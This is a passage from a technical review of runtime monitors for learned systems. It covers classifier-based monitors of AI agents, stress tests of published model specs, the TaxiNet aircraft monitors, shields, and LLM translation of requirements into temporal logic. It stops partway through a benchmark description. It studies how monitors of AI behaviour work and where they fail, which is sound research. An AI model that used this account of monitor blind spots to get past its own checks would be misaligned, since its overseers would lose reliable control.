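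Seshia and colleagues classify robustness over all inputs, invariance and monotonicity as "two-safety" properties, meaning that two traces are enough to expose any violation. In theory, such properties are not much harder to test than ordinary safety properties, because a program can run two copies of the system side by side and treat them as one system. An evaluation harness can easily do this by copying an application, lowering the income and submitting both versions, but a monitor on the live system has to wait for two nearly identical applications to arrive. With a language model, even the harness needs repeated runs, because two answers to the same input may differ by chance.

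Some fairness requirements need many more than two traces to check. Demographic parity, for example, requires every group to have the same probability of getting a loan, which no single pair of decisions can refute. A program can estimate these probabilities from many decisions, but the estimates describe the whole population and don't show whether any particular application was treated fairly.

### Data in place of a specification

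Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification". *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) reports that engineers commonly treat labelled images as the specification of a vision component. Monitors learned from such data check for indirect signs of error, such as an input unlike anything in training, but a component can handle an unusual input correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

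Labelled data specify the right answer only for the examples they contain. For twenty new images, there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to assign the labels "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and all of them are consistent with the training data. Training picks one, but the choice also depends on the network's design and the training method, so it can't serve as an independent standard for judging the network.

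Bensalem and colleagues define a network's generalisation error as the total probability of all inputs on which it differs from a ground truth function. This definition is exact, but applying it requires the ground truth, which nobody can write down. In practice, engineers estimate the component's overall error rate by asking people to label a sample of new inputs. A monitor can't use this rate to determine whether a particular output is wrong. People also disagree about how to label some images, and training can't remove that part of the error.

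*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests deriving specifications from how training examples are distributed among possible inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes "specification networks", trained separately to represent properties that nobody can define. An engineer could then require a driving network to slow down whenever a second network detects a stop sign, and regulators might publish reference networks for this purpose. Such a requirement is a precise formula that a generator can use, but errors in the second network can make its verdicts wrong.

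### Published behaviour documents

Companies that train language models now publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents seem to contradict the second premise, since the companies have written the conditions down.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested how far model specs settle what a model should do. They took 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. A language model scored each answer from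 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

That alone proves little about the documents, because different companies may want different behaviour. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share one document, the Model Spec. Three judge models read it and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. They found all five answers non-compliant or ambiguous for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and for 5.1% of requests on which the five models disagreed strongly. When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest. They reason that if five quite different answers all fail, the document may not allow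 any compliant answer. For example, when a request seeks risky information that has legitimate research uses, answering breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

The Model Spec also has gaps. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed every answer because the Model Spec gave no basis for preferring the helpful ones.

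The judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the resulting curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established science. Anyone who generates a judge from the same text must choose one of these readings, or the reading will depend on the judge model.

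These percentages don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to cause them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats the results as direct evidence of where specifications lack detail. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is rightly more cautious. Models may disagree because they differ in training or ability, not because the document is at fault, and if they all happen to resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing their responses won't reveal it.

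Xie and colleagues therefore examined the text itself. They split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, which they kept in plain language because formal languages tend to lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". They then grouped related rules of equal authority and had Claude Opus 5 look for pairs that no response could satisfy together. For each pair it found, the model had to describe a concrete situation where the rules conflicted and explain why the document's own exceptions did not resolve the conflict. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five. The method may have missed others, and nobody knows how many.

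In one of the five, a developer asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", which another program will read. One rule requires the model to translate the sentence without comment, and another requires it to point out the false premise. If a generator faithfully compiled both rules into checks, one check would report a violation whatever the model did.

### Predicates that come from a classifier

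The second obstacle remains even with a perfect formula, because a classifier may have to decide whether its predicates hold. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to promise a refund before a supervisor approves it. A classifier then has to decide which messages are promises, and may also have to decide whether a supervisor's typed message counts as approval.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies monitors that receive damaged traces. Events may go missing, repeat, swap places with a neighbour or be corrupted, meaning they turn into different events. The paper's examples are physical, such as messages from a Mars rover that arrive out of order, but a classifier's misreading has the same effect as corruption.

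They prove that if up to *l* events may be corrupt, a monitor must record something *k* + *l* times to establish that it happened at least *k* times. Suppose the shop wants to suspend an agent after three premature promises, and the classifier misreads at most two messages per run. The monitor has to count five promises to establish three, because if it counts four, two of them may be errors. As a result, an agent who makes exactly three, all correctly classified, is not suspended.

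The proof requires a fixed limit on the number of errors, but a classifier has an error rate, so its errors accumulate as the trace grows. At a 1% error rate, the classifier would misread about 10,000 of a million messages, and a monitor that waited for 10,000 extra sightings would be useless. For long traces, a more sensible measure is the fraction of alarms that are correct.

Suppose a classifier checks a million events, of which 0.1% are violations. It flags 95% of the violations (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the other events (its specificity).

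| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No violation | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are right. Perfect sensitivity would raise this to just 9.1%, because the huge number of events that aren't violations would still produce as many false alarms. Specificity would have to reach about 99.9% for half the alarms to be right. The same classifier would look excellent on a test set in which half the events were violations, since about 99% of its alarms would then be right.

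A second classifier could check every alarm. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90% of the remaining alarms would be right, but the system would miss roughly 48 more violations. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a sarcastic message that confuses one language model may well confuse another. Zheng and colleagues recommend that learned components report "unknown" when they are too uncertain, so that later stages do not treat a guess as a fact.

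The shop might also want a rule requiring the false-alarm rate to stay below some limit over a moving window. *SoK* notes that ordinary past-time temporal logic cannot express this rule because it cannot calculate a rate. Languages with numerical operations can express it, but somebody still has to determine which alarms were false.

### Checks that go out of date

The third obstacle is that learned components keep changing. Bensalem and colleagues describe developing them as a repeated cycle of improvement, so a check written for one version soon has to work on another.

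Some checks survive a change of model better than others. The monitor that compares refunds with approvals doesn't depend on the model, so the shop can keep it when the model is replaced, as long as the tools and their logs stay the same. The classifier that detects promises is more fragile, because its error rates were measured on the old model's messages and the new model may phrase promises differently. Engineers who derive a monitor from a simplified model of a network, as Păsăreanu and colleagues do, need to confirm after retraining that the simplified model still fits. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to keep contracts under version control and revise them along with the model, its training data and its domain of operation.

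Written policies change too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which a person requests a revision after a wrong classification or a new kind of attack. A language model then rewrites the relevant passages and checks them against the rest of the policy, and the person accepts or rejects the result. Several judge models also apply the policy to real conversations, and their disagreements show which passages need clearer wording. This process is sensible, but each revision can leave earlier checks testing the old wording.

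Policies and models also change at different times. Xie and colleagues point out that OpenAI updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and that outsiders don't know which version a given model learned from. If a model fails a check generated from the latest text, it may have broken a rule it learned, or the rule may be newer than the model. Rerunning the generator after every revision is easy, but somebody then has to confirm that the new checks still match the policy's meaning, and a change in the score may come from the new checks rather than the model.

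## Case studies of monitors for machines with learned perception and control

Engineers who build monitors for aircraft, cars and robots usually start from a requirement on the whole machine, such as "the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centreline". This is easy to write as a formula, whereas nobody can define exactly what a taxiway's centreline looks like to a camera. The four main ways to use the requirement are to compile it directly into a monitor, learn from simulations when the machine will violate it, calculate which perception errors would cause a violation, or synthesise a filter that replaces unsafe actions. Much of the evidence concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that uses a camera to help an aircraft follow a taxiway's centreline.

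### Compiling a requirement into flight code

Engineers can generate a monitor with three NASA tools. They write requirements in FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), Ogma turns these into specifications for Copilot, and Copilot compiles the specifications into the monitor.

FRET accepts a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) lists its five fields: scope, condition, component, timing and response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are required. A taxiing requirement could read "in taxi mode the aircraft shall always satisfy centreline_distance <= 8", where "in taxi mode" is the scope and "always" is the timing. The tools derive the temporal logic formula from the sentence, so the engineer doesn't have to write it.

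*From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) describes turning requirements written in FRET into Copilot monitors for ICAROUS, NASA's software for autonomous unmanned aircraft. Copilot generates C code that allocates no memory at run time and takes a predictable amount of time to run, which matters on a small flight computer. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) applies the same approach to robots that use ROS2, a common robotics framework.

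People still do the work that comes before compilation. For *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), an industrial partner supplied 14 English requirements for an aircraft engine controller and 20 abstract test cases. The researchers rewrote the requirements in FRETISH, and the partner's engineers reviewed them in meetings and cleared up ambiguities.

The compiled taxiing monitor would also need a value for "centreline_distance". If that value came from TaxiNet, the monitor would share the network's mistakes.

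### Independent estimates of an aircraft's position

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins that gets the distance from other sources. The demonstration's design follows a standard for unmanned aircraft from the standards organisation ASTM, in which a safety monitor disengages a complex function that is behaving unsafely and starts a recovery function.

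TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a controller steers accordingly. Three monitors estimate the distance separately:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity readings, and is the preferred source.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and can also correct the GPS position.
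- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration readings, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when neither of the others is available.

A selector picks the most reliable estimate, and a contingency manager uses it to command the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The manager considers where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

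The team synthesised the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, but engineers chose and wrote the conventional algorithms in the three position monitors.

To test the system, the team deliberately trained TaxiNet badly. One version learned only from morning images and then taxied at 4 p.m. in simulation, and another learned from afternoon images and taxied at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. These are individual demonstrations, so they do not give a rate of missed or unnecessary interventions.

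Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS independently measures the aircraft's position. No such instrument exists for deciding whether an object is a pedestrian. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that the monitor must meet a higher standard of assurance than the function it monitors, and so must any software that prepares the network's inputs if the monitor relies on it.

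### A compiled monitor for a pedestrian detector

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) monitored YOLOv4, an object-detection network, in a simulated car. If the network classifies an object within 30 metres ahead as a pedestrian, it must keep detecting that object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object remains there. Yang and Wang wrote this requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that vary over time, and generated a C++ monitor from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's processor time and under 1 MB of memory.

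Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenes and 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult scenes, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). With so few failures, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenes. Yang and Wang calculate that this is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% per scene. Their method also tunes the thresholds on ordinary and difficult data, so the rate could be higher on roads unlike the simulated ones.

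The detection rate is also partly circular. Yang and Wang measured the network's failures with the same property that the monitor checks, so the monitor should catch nearly all of them. In the two cases it missed, the network classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a "statue", with high confidence. The requirement only covers objects that the network classifies as pedestrians, so it does not apply to a pedestrian the network never recognises as one.

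Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. The rule would improve an evaluation harness in a simulator but not the monitor on the road, which has no access to ground truth.

The formulas in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) divide in the same way. In the paper's automated parking example, one formula refers to the true state of the world, because it requires the detector to report every real pedestrian within a set distance, at nearly the right position. A rule for the planner requires that if the car is moving, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. This rule uses only signals inside the car, so a program can compile it into a monitor.

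### Learning when the machine is safe to use

Engineers can state what an aircraft must do without knowing when its network will make it fail. TaxiNet might have trouble with rain, low sun or long skid marks, for example. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, use a toolkit called VerifAI to learn the operational design domain from simulations:

1. An engineer describes the possible situations in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. In the taxiing example, the time is between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., it rains in a third of runs, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
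2. VerifAI samples situations and runs each one in a flight simulator.
3. It checks each run against a formal requirement, such as never being more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than 10 time steps. The simulator supplies the true position.
4. It discards information that a monitor could not reliably observe on a real aircraft. Torfah and colleagues suggest keeping the weather and the time of day, and leaving out the camera images and TaxiNet's own estimates.
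5. It cuts each run into short windows and labels each window by what happens afterwards. It looks far enough ahead to give a human or a backup system time to take over.
6. It resolves conflicts between windows that contain the same observations but have different labels.
7. A learning algorithm fits a monitor to the labelled windows.

The resulting monitor predicts violations from the conditions, so it can warn a pilot before the aircraft strays. Even with the best algorithm, some predictions will be wrong, because two runs can give the monitor identical inputs and end differently.

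Some learning algorithms come with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. If an algorithm chooses among 1,000 candidate monitors and finds one that fits all the data from (ln 1,000 + ln 100) / 0.01, or about 1,150, independent runs, we can be 99% confident that this monitor is wrong on at most 1% of new runs. Conflicting labels make a perfect fit impossible, and a similar guarantee then requires many more runs. The guarantee applies only to runs drawn from the same Scenic program. If it rains a third of the time in the program but half the time at the real airport, the 1% limit may not hold.

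An active learner chooses its own simulations. It tests a candidate monitor on new runs, adds the runs that the monitor misclassified to the training data, and learns a new monitor. This finds rare failures with fewer runs. But the chosen runs do not reflect how often each situation occurs, so engineers need a separate random sample to estimate the monitor's error rate.

The same simulations can serve as an evaluation suite. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used VerifAI to search for conditions in which an aircraft using TaxiNet strayed far from the centreline, diagnosed the causes, and retrained the network on synthetic images. Torfah and colleagues report that the retraining eliminated several of the failures and improved overall performance.

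### Estimating risk with robust Markov models

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn a model of the whole system and use it to calculate the risk of a violation. They use hidden Markov models, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations of those states. In one of their examples, an aircraft descends towards a runway that ground vehicles are crossing. The monitor uses each vehicle's approximate observed position to estimate the probability of a collision within a set number of steps.

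A model learned from few runs can have badly wrong probabilities. Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each probability, and the monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow. Suppose a vehicle can either stop or enter the runway, and the interval for entering starts at 0.01 to 0.99 and counts as much as 10 observations. If the vehicle enters once in 10 simulated visits to that state, the interval narrows to 0.055 to 0.545. If it enters 9 times in 90 visits, the interval narrows to 0.091 to 0.189. The observed frequency is 10% in both cases, but the interval is wider with fewer visits, so the monitor reports a higher risk.

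To decide where more data is needed, the method also calculates the lowest and highest possible risk for a set of sample traces, then runs more simulations around the traces where the two differ most. In one robot example, this gave an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states. It made little difference in a small version of the airport example.

Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal monitor that uses the true probabilities. In a test with two robots, ordinary hidden Markov models underestimated the risk on almost half the traces, while the interval models almost always overestimated it. The interval models missed fewer dangerous traces than the ideal monitor in every example the researchers could assess properly, except a version of snakes and ladders with some state information removed. Results were poor on the larger airport models. One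 did not finish within 12 hours, and for another (10,760 states) every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's.

These tests favour the method, because the simulated systems were Markov models and the learner was generally given their states and possible transitions. The tests also represented perception errors as random noise. A real network may fail for several seconds in a row when the sun is low, and a model without a state for low sun would underestimate that risk.

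### Working out which perception errors matter

A monitor could allow perception errors that do not endanger the aircraft. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a monitor without analysing the network. It calculates the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe.

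The example is again TaxiNet. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it. The simplest version divides distance into three bands (left, centre and right) and heading into three (turned left, straight and turned right), so the network has nine possible estimates. For each estimate, the controller steers left, steers right or goes straight.

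The calculation starts from a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement, and allows the network to output any estimate at any time:

1. Mark every state in which the aircraft breaks a safety limit as an error.
2. Work backwards, and also mark any state from which the aircraft could reach an error whatever the network did next.
3. Hide everything the monitor cannot observe, and merge the states that it can no longer tell apart. If any of the merged states is an error, the whole group counts as one.
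4. Allow any sequence of estimates that the model never produces, since it cannot cause an error there.
5. Remove the error states. The remaining machine accepts exactly the sequences of estimates that are guaranteed to be safe.

When the aircraft is in the right-hand band and turned to the right, it has to steer left. The network can report this position and heading correctly, or wrongly report that the aircraft is in the centre but turned right, or on the right but heading straight. The controller steers left in all three cases, so the monitor accepts all three estimates.

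A monitor that receives only estimates must generally be stricter than one that also receives the true position. But in this model the aircraft always responds to a command in the same way, so the monitor can calculate the true position from the starting point and the commands so far. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface would make the calculated position drift from the true one, and the guarantee would fail.

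The monitors are small. With 101 distance bands, the model had 92,709 states and the monitor had 301. A laptop generated the monitor in about 82 seconds.

To test how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model. In the version they published, when the aircraft was in the left band, the network placed it in the central band 68% of the time. Using a model checker, they confirmed that the monitored system never broke either safety limit. They also found that the probability of the monitor stopping the system approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. For illustration, if the monitor had an independent 0.1% chance of stopping the aircraft at each step, it would do so within 1,000 steps about 63% of the time. The proof treats stopping as safe, but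 an aircraft that stops on an active runway creates a new danger.

The method also gives a set of acceptable estimates for each true position, so an evaluation harness can score the network on labelled images without penalizing harmless errors. Boeing, the industrial partner, was using these conditions to help write requirements for the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues left testing and training the network with them to future work.

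### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield blocks a learned controller's unsafe actions or replaces them with safe ones. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) survey shields and explain that a monitor may intervene too late if it waits until the trace is about to violate the specification.

For example, suppose a robot approaches a wall. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves a number of metres equal to its new speed. If it is 3 metres from the wall at speed 2 and keeps that speed, it ends up 1 metre away without crashing. But at the next step, even if it brakes to speed 1, it will move 1 metre and hit the wall. The shield must therefore make it brake when it is still 3 metres away.

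A program can find such states by treating the task as a game between the controller and its environment. It starts with all states that satisfy the specification and repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead outside the set, until nothing changes. The shield then allows an action only if every possible result stays inside the remaining set. It is "maximally permissive", meaning it blocks only actions that could eventually lead to a violation. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

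All this requires a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety. For the robot, that means its braking distance and how the wall or any other obstacle can move. If the model leaves out that the floor is slippery, the shield may allow a fatal action. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as the colour of the wall.

When events are random, no action may be completely safe. A probabilistic shield calculates the chance that each action will keep the system safe, and blocks actions whose chance is below a threshold. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues describe a study in which researchers wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and produced the safest learned players available for those games at the time. Large environments are harder, because computing and storing a verdict for every state and action can take too much time and memory.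 Some shields instead analyse only the next few steps while the system runs, but the version in the survey has no limit on how long this takes, so it suits machines that can wait for the analysis to finish.

Physical machines operate in continuous space and time, where no algorithm can compute a maximally permissive shield in general. Engineers therefore use simpler models or accept a shield that also blocks some safe actions. The shield also needs the current state as input, so if a neural network estimates that state from camera images, the network's errors carry over to the shield.

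### Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also build a monitor from the network itself, without a system requirement or a model of the environment. An activation monitor records the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data and raises an alarm when a new input produces values outside those ranges. Other monitors estimate the network's uncertainty, for example by measuring how much several trained networks disagree.

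These monitors check for unfamiliar inputs rather than violations of requirements. They can also miss unfamiliar inputs because, as Könighofer and colleagues note, such inputs can still produce confident outputs.

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend such indirect measures because engineers generally cannot define a deep learning system's violations precisely. They suggest testing a monitor by checking whether it flags artificially altered data, but this doesn't show how many of the network's mistakes the monitor would catch. In the Collins demonstration, a confidence monitor of this type only helped the system resume after slowing or halting, while the position monitors checked the safety requirement.

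A monitor can use conformal prediction to account for forecast error when checking a requirement. Suppose a program forecasts how far an aircraft will be from the centreline in five seconds, and engineers compare its forecasts with the true distances in 99 test runs. They take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, say 1.2 metres. In a new run of the same kind, the error will be at most 1.2 metres with at least 95% probability. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm whenever the forecast plus 1.2 metres exceeds the allowed distance.

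This guarantee holds on average over runs like those in the test, so 95% isn't guaranteed in fog if the test contained little fog. False alarms can also still be frequent when the margin is large. Skurka and colleagues found that a conformal monitor was much less accurate than their interval models. They attribute this to the monitor being designed for systems without random behaviour.

### From the simulator to the runway

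Most of these results come from simulation. When VerifAI finds that TaxiNet fails in certain conditions, engineers learn where to look for failures on a real aircraft. A failure could still be an artefact of how the simulator draws rain, so they need to confirm it with real images.

Simulated failure rates are less useful outside the simulator. Yang and Wang's network failed in 31 of 100 scenes that they designed to be difficult, so the figure doesn't predict how often it would fail on a road. Even in a perfectly realistic simulator, the rate would depend on how often each kind of scene appears.

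Proofs about shields and weakest assumptions hold for every run of the model, but they apply to the real machine only if it behaves as the model predicts. Engineers can partly check this by comparing the machine's response to each command with the predicted one. If a real aircraft turns less sharply than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies, and a monitor can report that.

Tests on real machines are rarer. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues) reports that monitoring the operational design domain in flight tests can improve safety and reduce misdetections. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test by Cofer and colleagues of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance. Boeing (2025) describes taxiing a single-engine Cessna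 at a NASA facility while engineers sent digital commands from a trailer and the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. This demonstration does not show how well a generated monitor would catch a perception failure.

Even a successful series of real tests gives limited evidence about rare failures. If a monitor missed no failures in 300 independent flights, we could be 95% confident only that it misses a failure on fewer than about 1% of flights.

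## Controlled tests of translation from plain language to checks

In controlled tests, researchers start with either the correct formula or a set of programs known to comply with or violate the specification. Current language models usually translate short requirements into temporal logic correctly, but they make more mistakes as formulas grow. Their checks for real software often require more than the specification does.

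### Thirty-six difficult sentences

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) asked five experts for sentences that a neural network would find hard to translate into LTL. The experts wrote 36, each with its intended formula and with letters in place of real predicates. The best model, OpenAI's Codex, translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly on the first attempt.

The tool also shows which phrase each piece of the formula came from, so a user can correct one piece and rerun the translation. With at most three rounds of correction, the total rose to 31 (86.1%). But the researchers made the corrections themselves and had the experts' formulas to aim for. An engineer who doesn't know the right formula might do worse.

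One error was to translate "whenever *a* holds, *b* holds as well" as G(*a* ∧ *b*) instead of G(*a* → *b*). If *a* means "the agent issues a refund" and *b* means "an approval is on file", a monitor that checks the wrong formula reports a violation as soon as the agent does anything other than issue a refund.

At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. For "whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant that *b* must hold at the same step or at the next one. Codex required *b* exactly two steps later, and many readers would expect *b* at both of the next two steps. Cosler and colleagues accepted only the expert's reading, so the 44.4% partly measures how well Codex guessed what the experts meant.

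Some of the experts' formulas also seem to be wrong. For "not a holds at most two timestamps", the reference is ¬G¬(a ∧ X a), which means that at some point *a* holds twice in a row. If *a* holds only at the first two steps of a run, the run satisfies this formula but violates any plausible reading of the sentence. Later studies reuse these sentences, so they may count some correct translations as errors.

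### Generating a whole monitor by prompting

Cohen and Peled (2025), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, used GPT-4 for every step from the sentence to a working monitor:

1. GPT-4 replaces phrases such as "the repair station" with variables, then translates the sentence into a formula about the past.
2. It splits the formula into its parts and writes an equation for each. To check its work, it counts the variables and operators and compares the totals with those in the formula. If they differ, it starts this stage again.
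3. It writes a monitor in Python, following a prompt that explains a standard algorithm. The monitor stores the current and previous value of each part. For example, "*p* since *q*" is true now if *q* is true now, or if *p* is true now and "*p* since *q*" was true at the previous event.
4. It writes one trace that should satisfy the original sentence and one that should violate it, then runs the monitor on both. If a verdict is wrong, it returns to stage 3.

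Cohen and Peled rewrote 30 of the 36 expert sentences in the past tense. GPT-4 translated 28 of them correctly, compared with 14 for Google's Gemini and 13 for GPT-3.5. The rewriting may have removed some ambiguities, so these results aren't directly comparable with Codex's 16 out of 36. In the second stage, GPT-4 handled 25 of the 30 formulas without the counting checks, and all 30 with the checks and up to ten attempts.

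Cohen and Peled then ran the full process on 15 sentences and compared each monitor with a conventional tool on 1,000 random traces. They report accurate monitors for 94.34% of the specifications, but no whole number out of 15 gives that percentage (14 would be 93.33%). The figure may be a misprint or an average over traces. The final self-check was right about 11 of the 15 monitors and wrongly rejected the other four. If 14 monitors were correct, the self-check was tested on only one faulty monitor. Cohen and Peled call the results preliminary.

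Ordinary compilers already handle the second and third stages and come with proofs, so there is little reason to use a language model for either. A conventional parser would not have failed on five of 30 formulas, as the language model did. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) cites this work as evidence that language models can help with translation, but argues that monitor generation must remain formal.

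The fourth stage is more useful because GPT-4 writes the test traces from the sentence, not the formula, so the traces could expose a mistranslation. In a separate test, 78 of the 90 traces meant to satisfy the sentence did so, and 85 of the 90 meant to violate it did. But when a trace exposes a problem, the process only rewrites the monitor's code, which can't repair a wrong formula.

### Newer models and longer formulas

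Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested newer models on a much larger set. They generated 897 random formulas and added 578 rewritten versions. Fixed grammatical rules produced one description of each of the 1,475 formulas, and three language models each paraphrased it. A translation counted as correct if the Spot library found it logically equivalent to the original formula.

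With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69.0% of the 5,900 descriptions correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 66.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested. Some formulas had as many as 80 operators and variables, far more than most engineers' requirements, so the models would probably do better on a rule like the shop's.

The paraphrases caused errors too. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about 10 percentage points. The review could hardly lower a score, because it skipped faulty paraphrases for which at least one model had produced the expected translation by luck.

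Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.2%, equivalent to 32 out of 42, on a smaller set of requirements that includes the 36 expert sentences. A perfect translator might not score much higher, because at least nine of the expert sentences are ambiguous and some of the reference formulas look wrong.

Real requirements may be easier to translate. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from industrial and university documents, with five attempts per model at each requirement. They judged the 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that matched the requirement's meaning, even if it differed from their own version. GPT-5.2 was right in 83% of single attempts. Several models produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 14 of the 15 requirements, but someone would still have to recognise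 a correct one.

### Connecting a formula to a real system

Both the expert sentences and the random formulas use placeholders, so they don't test whether a model can connect a phrase to the right event in a real system. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tests this step separately. In its warehouse example, the model must translate "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" into deliver(bench, loading_dock).

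English and colleagues tested a small fine-tuned model on sentences that already contained placeholders, and it translated every sentence correctly in all three of their simulated settings. When the software also had to find the predicates and match them to the system, the best combination of methods scored only 46.2% to 60.1%. The study used older, fairly small models such as GPT-4.1-mini, and current models would probably do better.

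English and colleagues also supply two traces for each formula, one that satisfies it and one that violates it. These traces offer a practical way to measure faithfulness when two formulas use different predicate names and a program can't compare them directly, but two are too few to do so reliably. In the warehouse setting, the best predicate-matching method found all of a sentence's predicates only 13.0% of the time, yet 46.2% of the finished formulas counted as correct. Some formulas with a wrong predicate probably still gave the right verdict on both traces, since the scores for finished formulas are almost identical to those from the trace test.

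*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) handles differing names by using a judge model to compare formulas. The researchers tested six judges and chose the one that agreed best with human experts. This allows more variation in wording, but the judge's mistakes affect the measured accuracy.

Passing an automatic sanity check is much weaker evidence that a translation is correct. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a translator and used Spot to check whether some runs could satisfy each formula and others could violate it. About 86% of the formulas passed, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a set of aids for a small model, Mistral-7B, raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

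### Generating checks for real software

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuardBench*, tested whether coding agents can write whole evaluation harnesses, with both scenarios and checks. Coding agents are language models with tools to read, edit and run code. The benchmark has 291 tasks based on 30 features of software from 13 Python repositories. Each feature came with a written specification, a correct implementation and a set of tests. Zhong and colleagues built the tasks in four steps:

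1. Claude Opus 5 split each specification into requirements that a program could violate one at a time.
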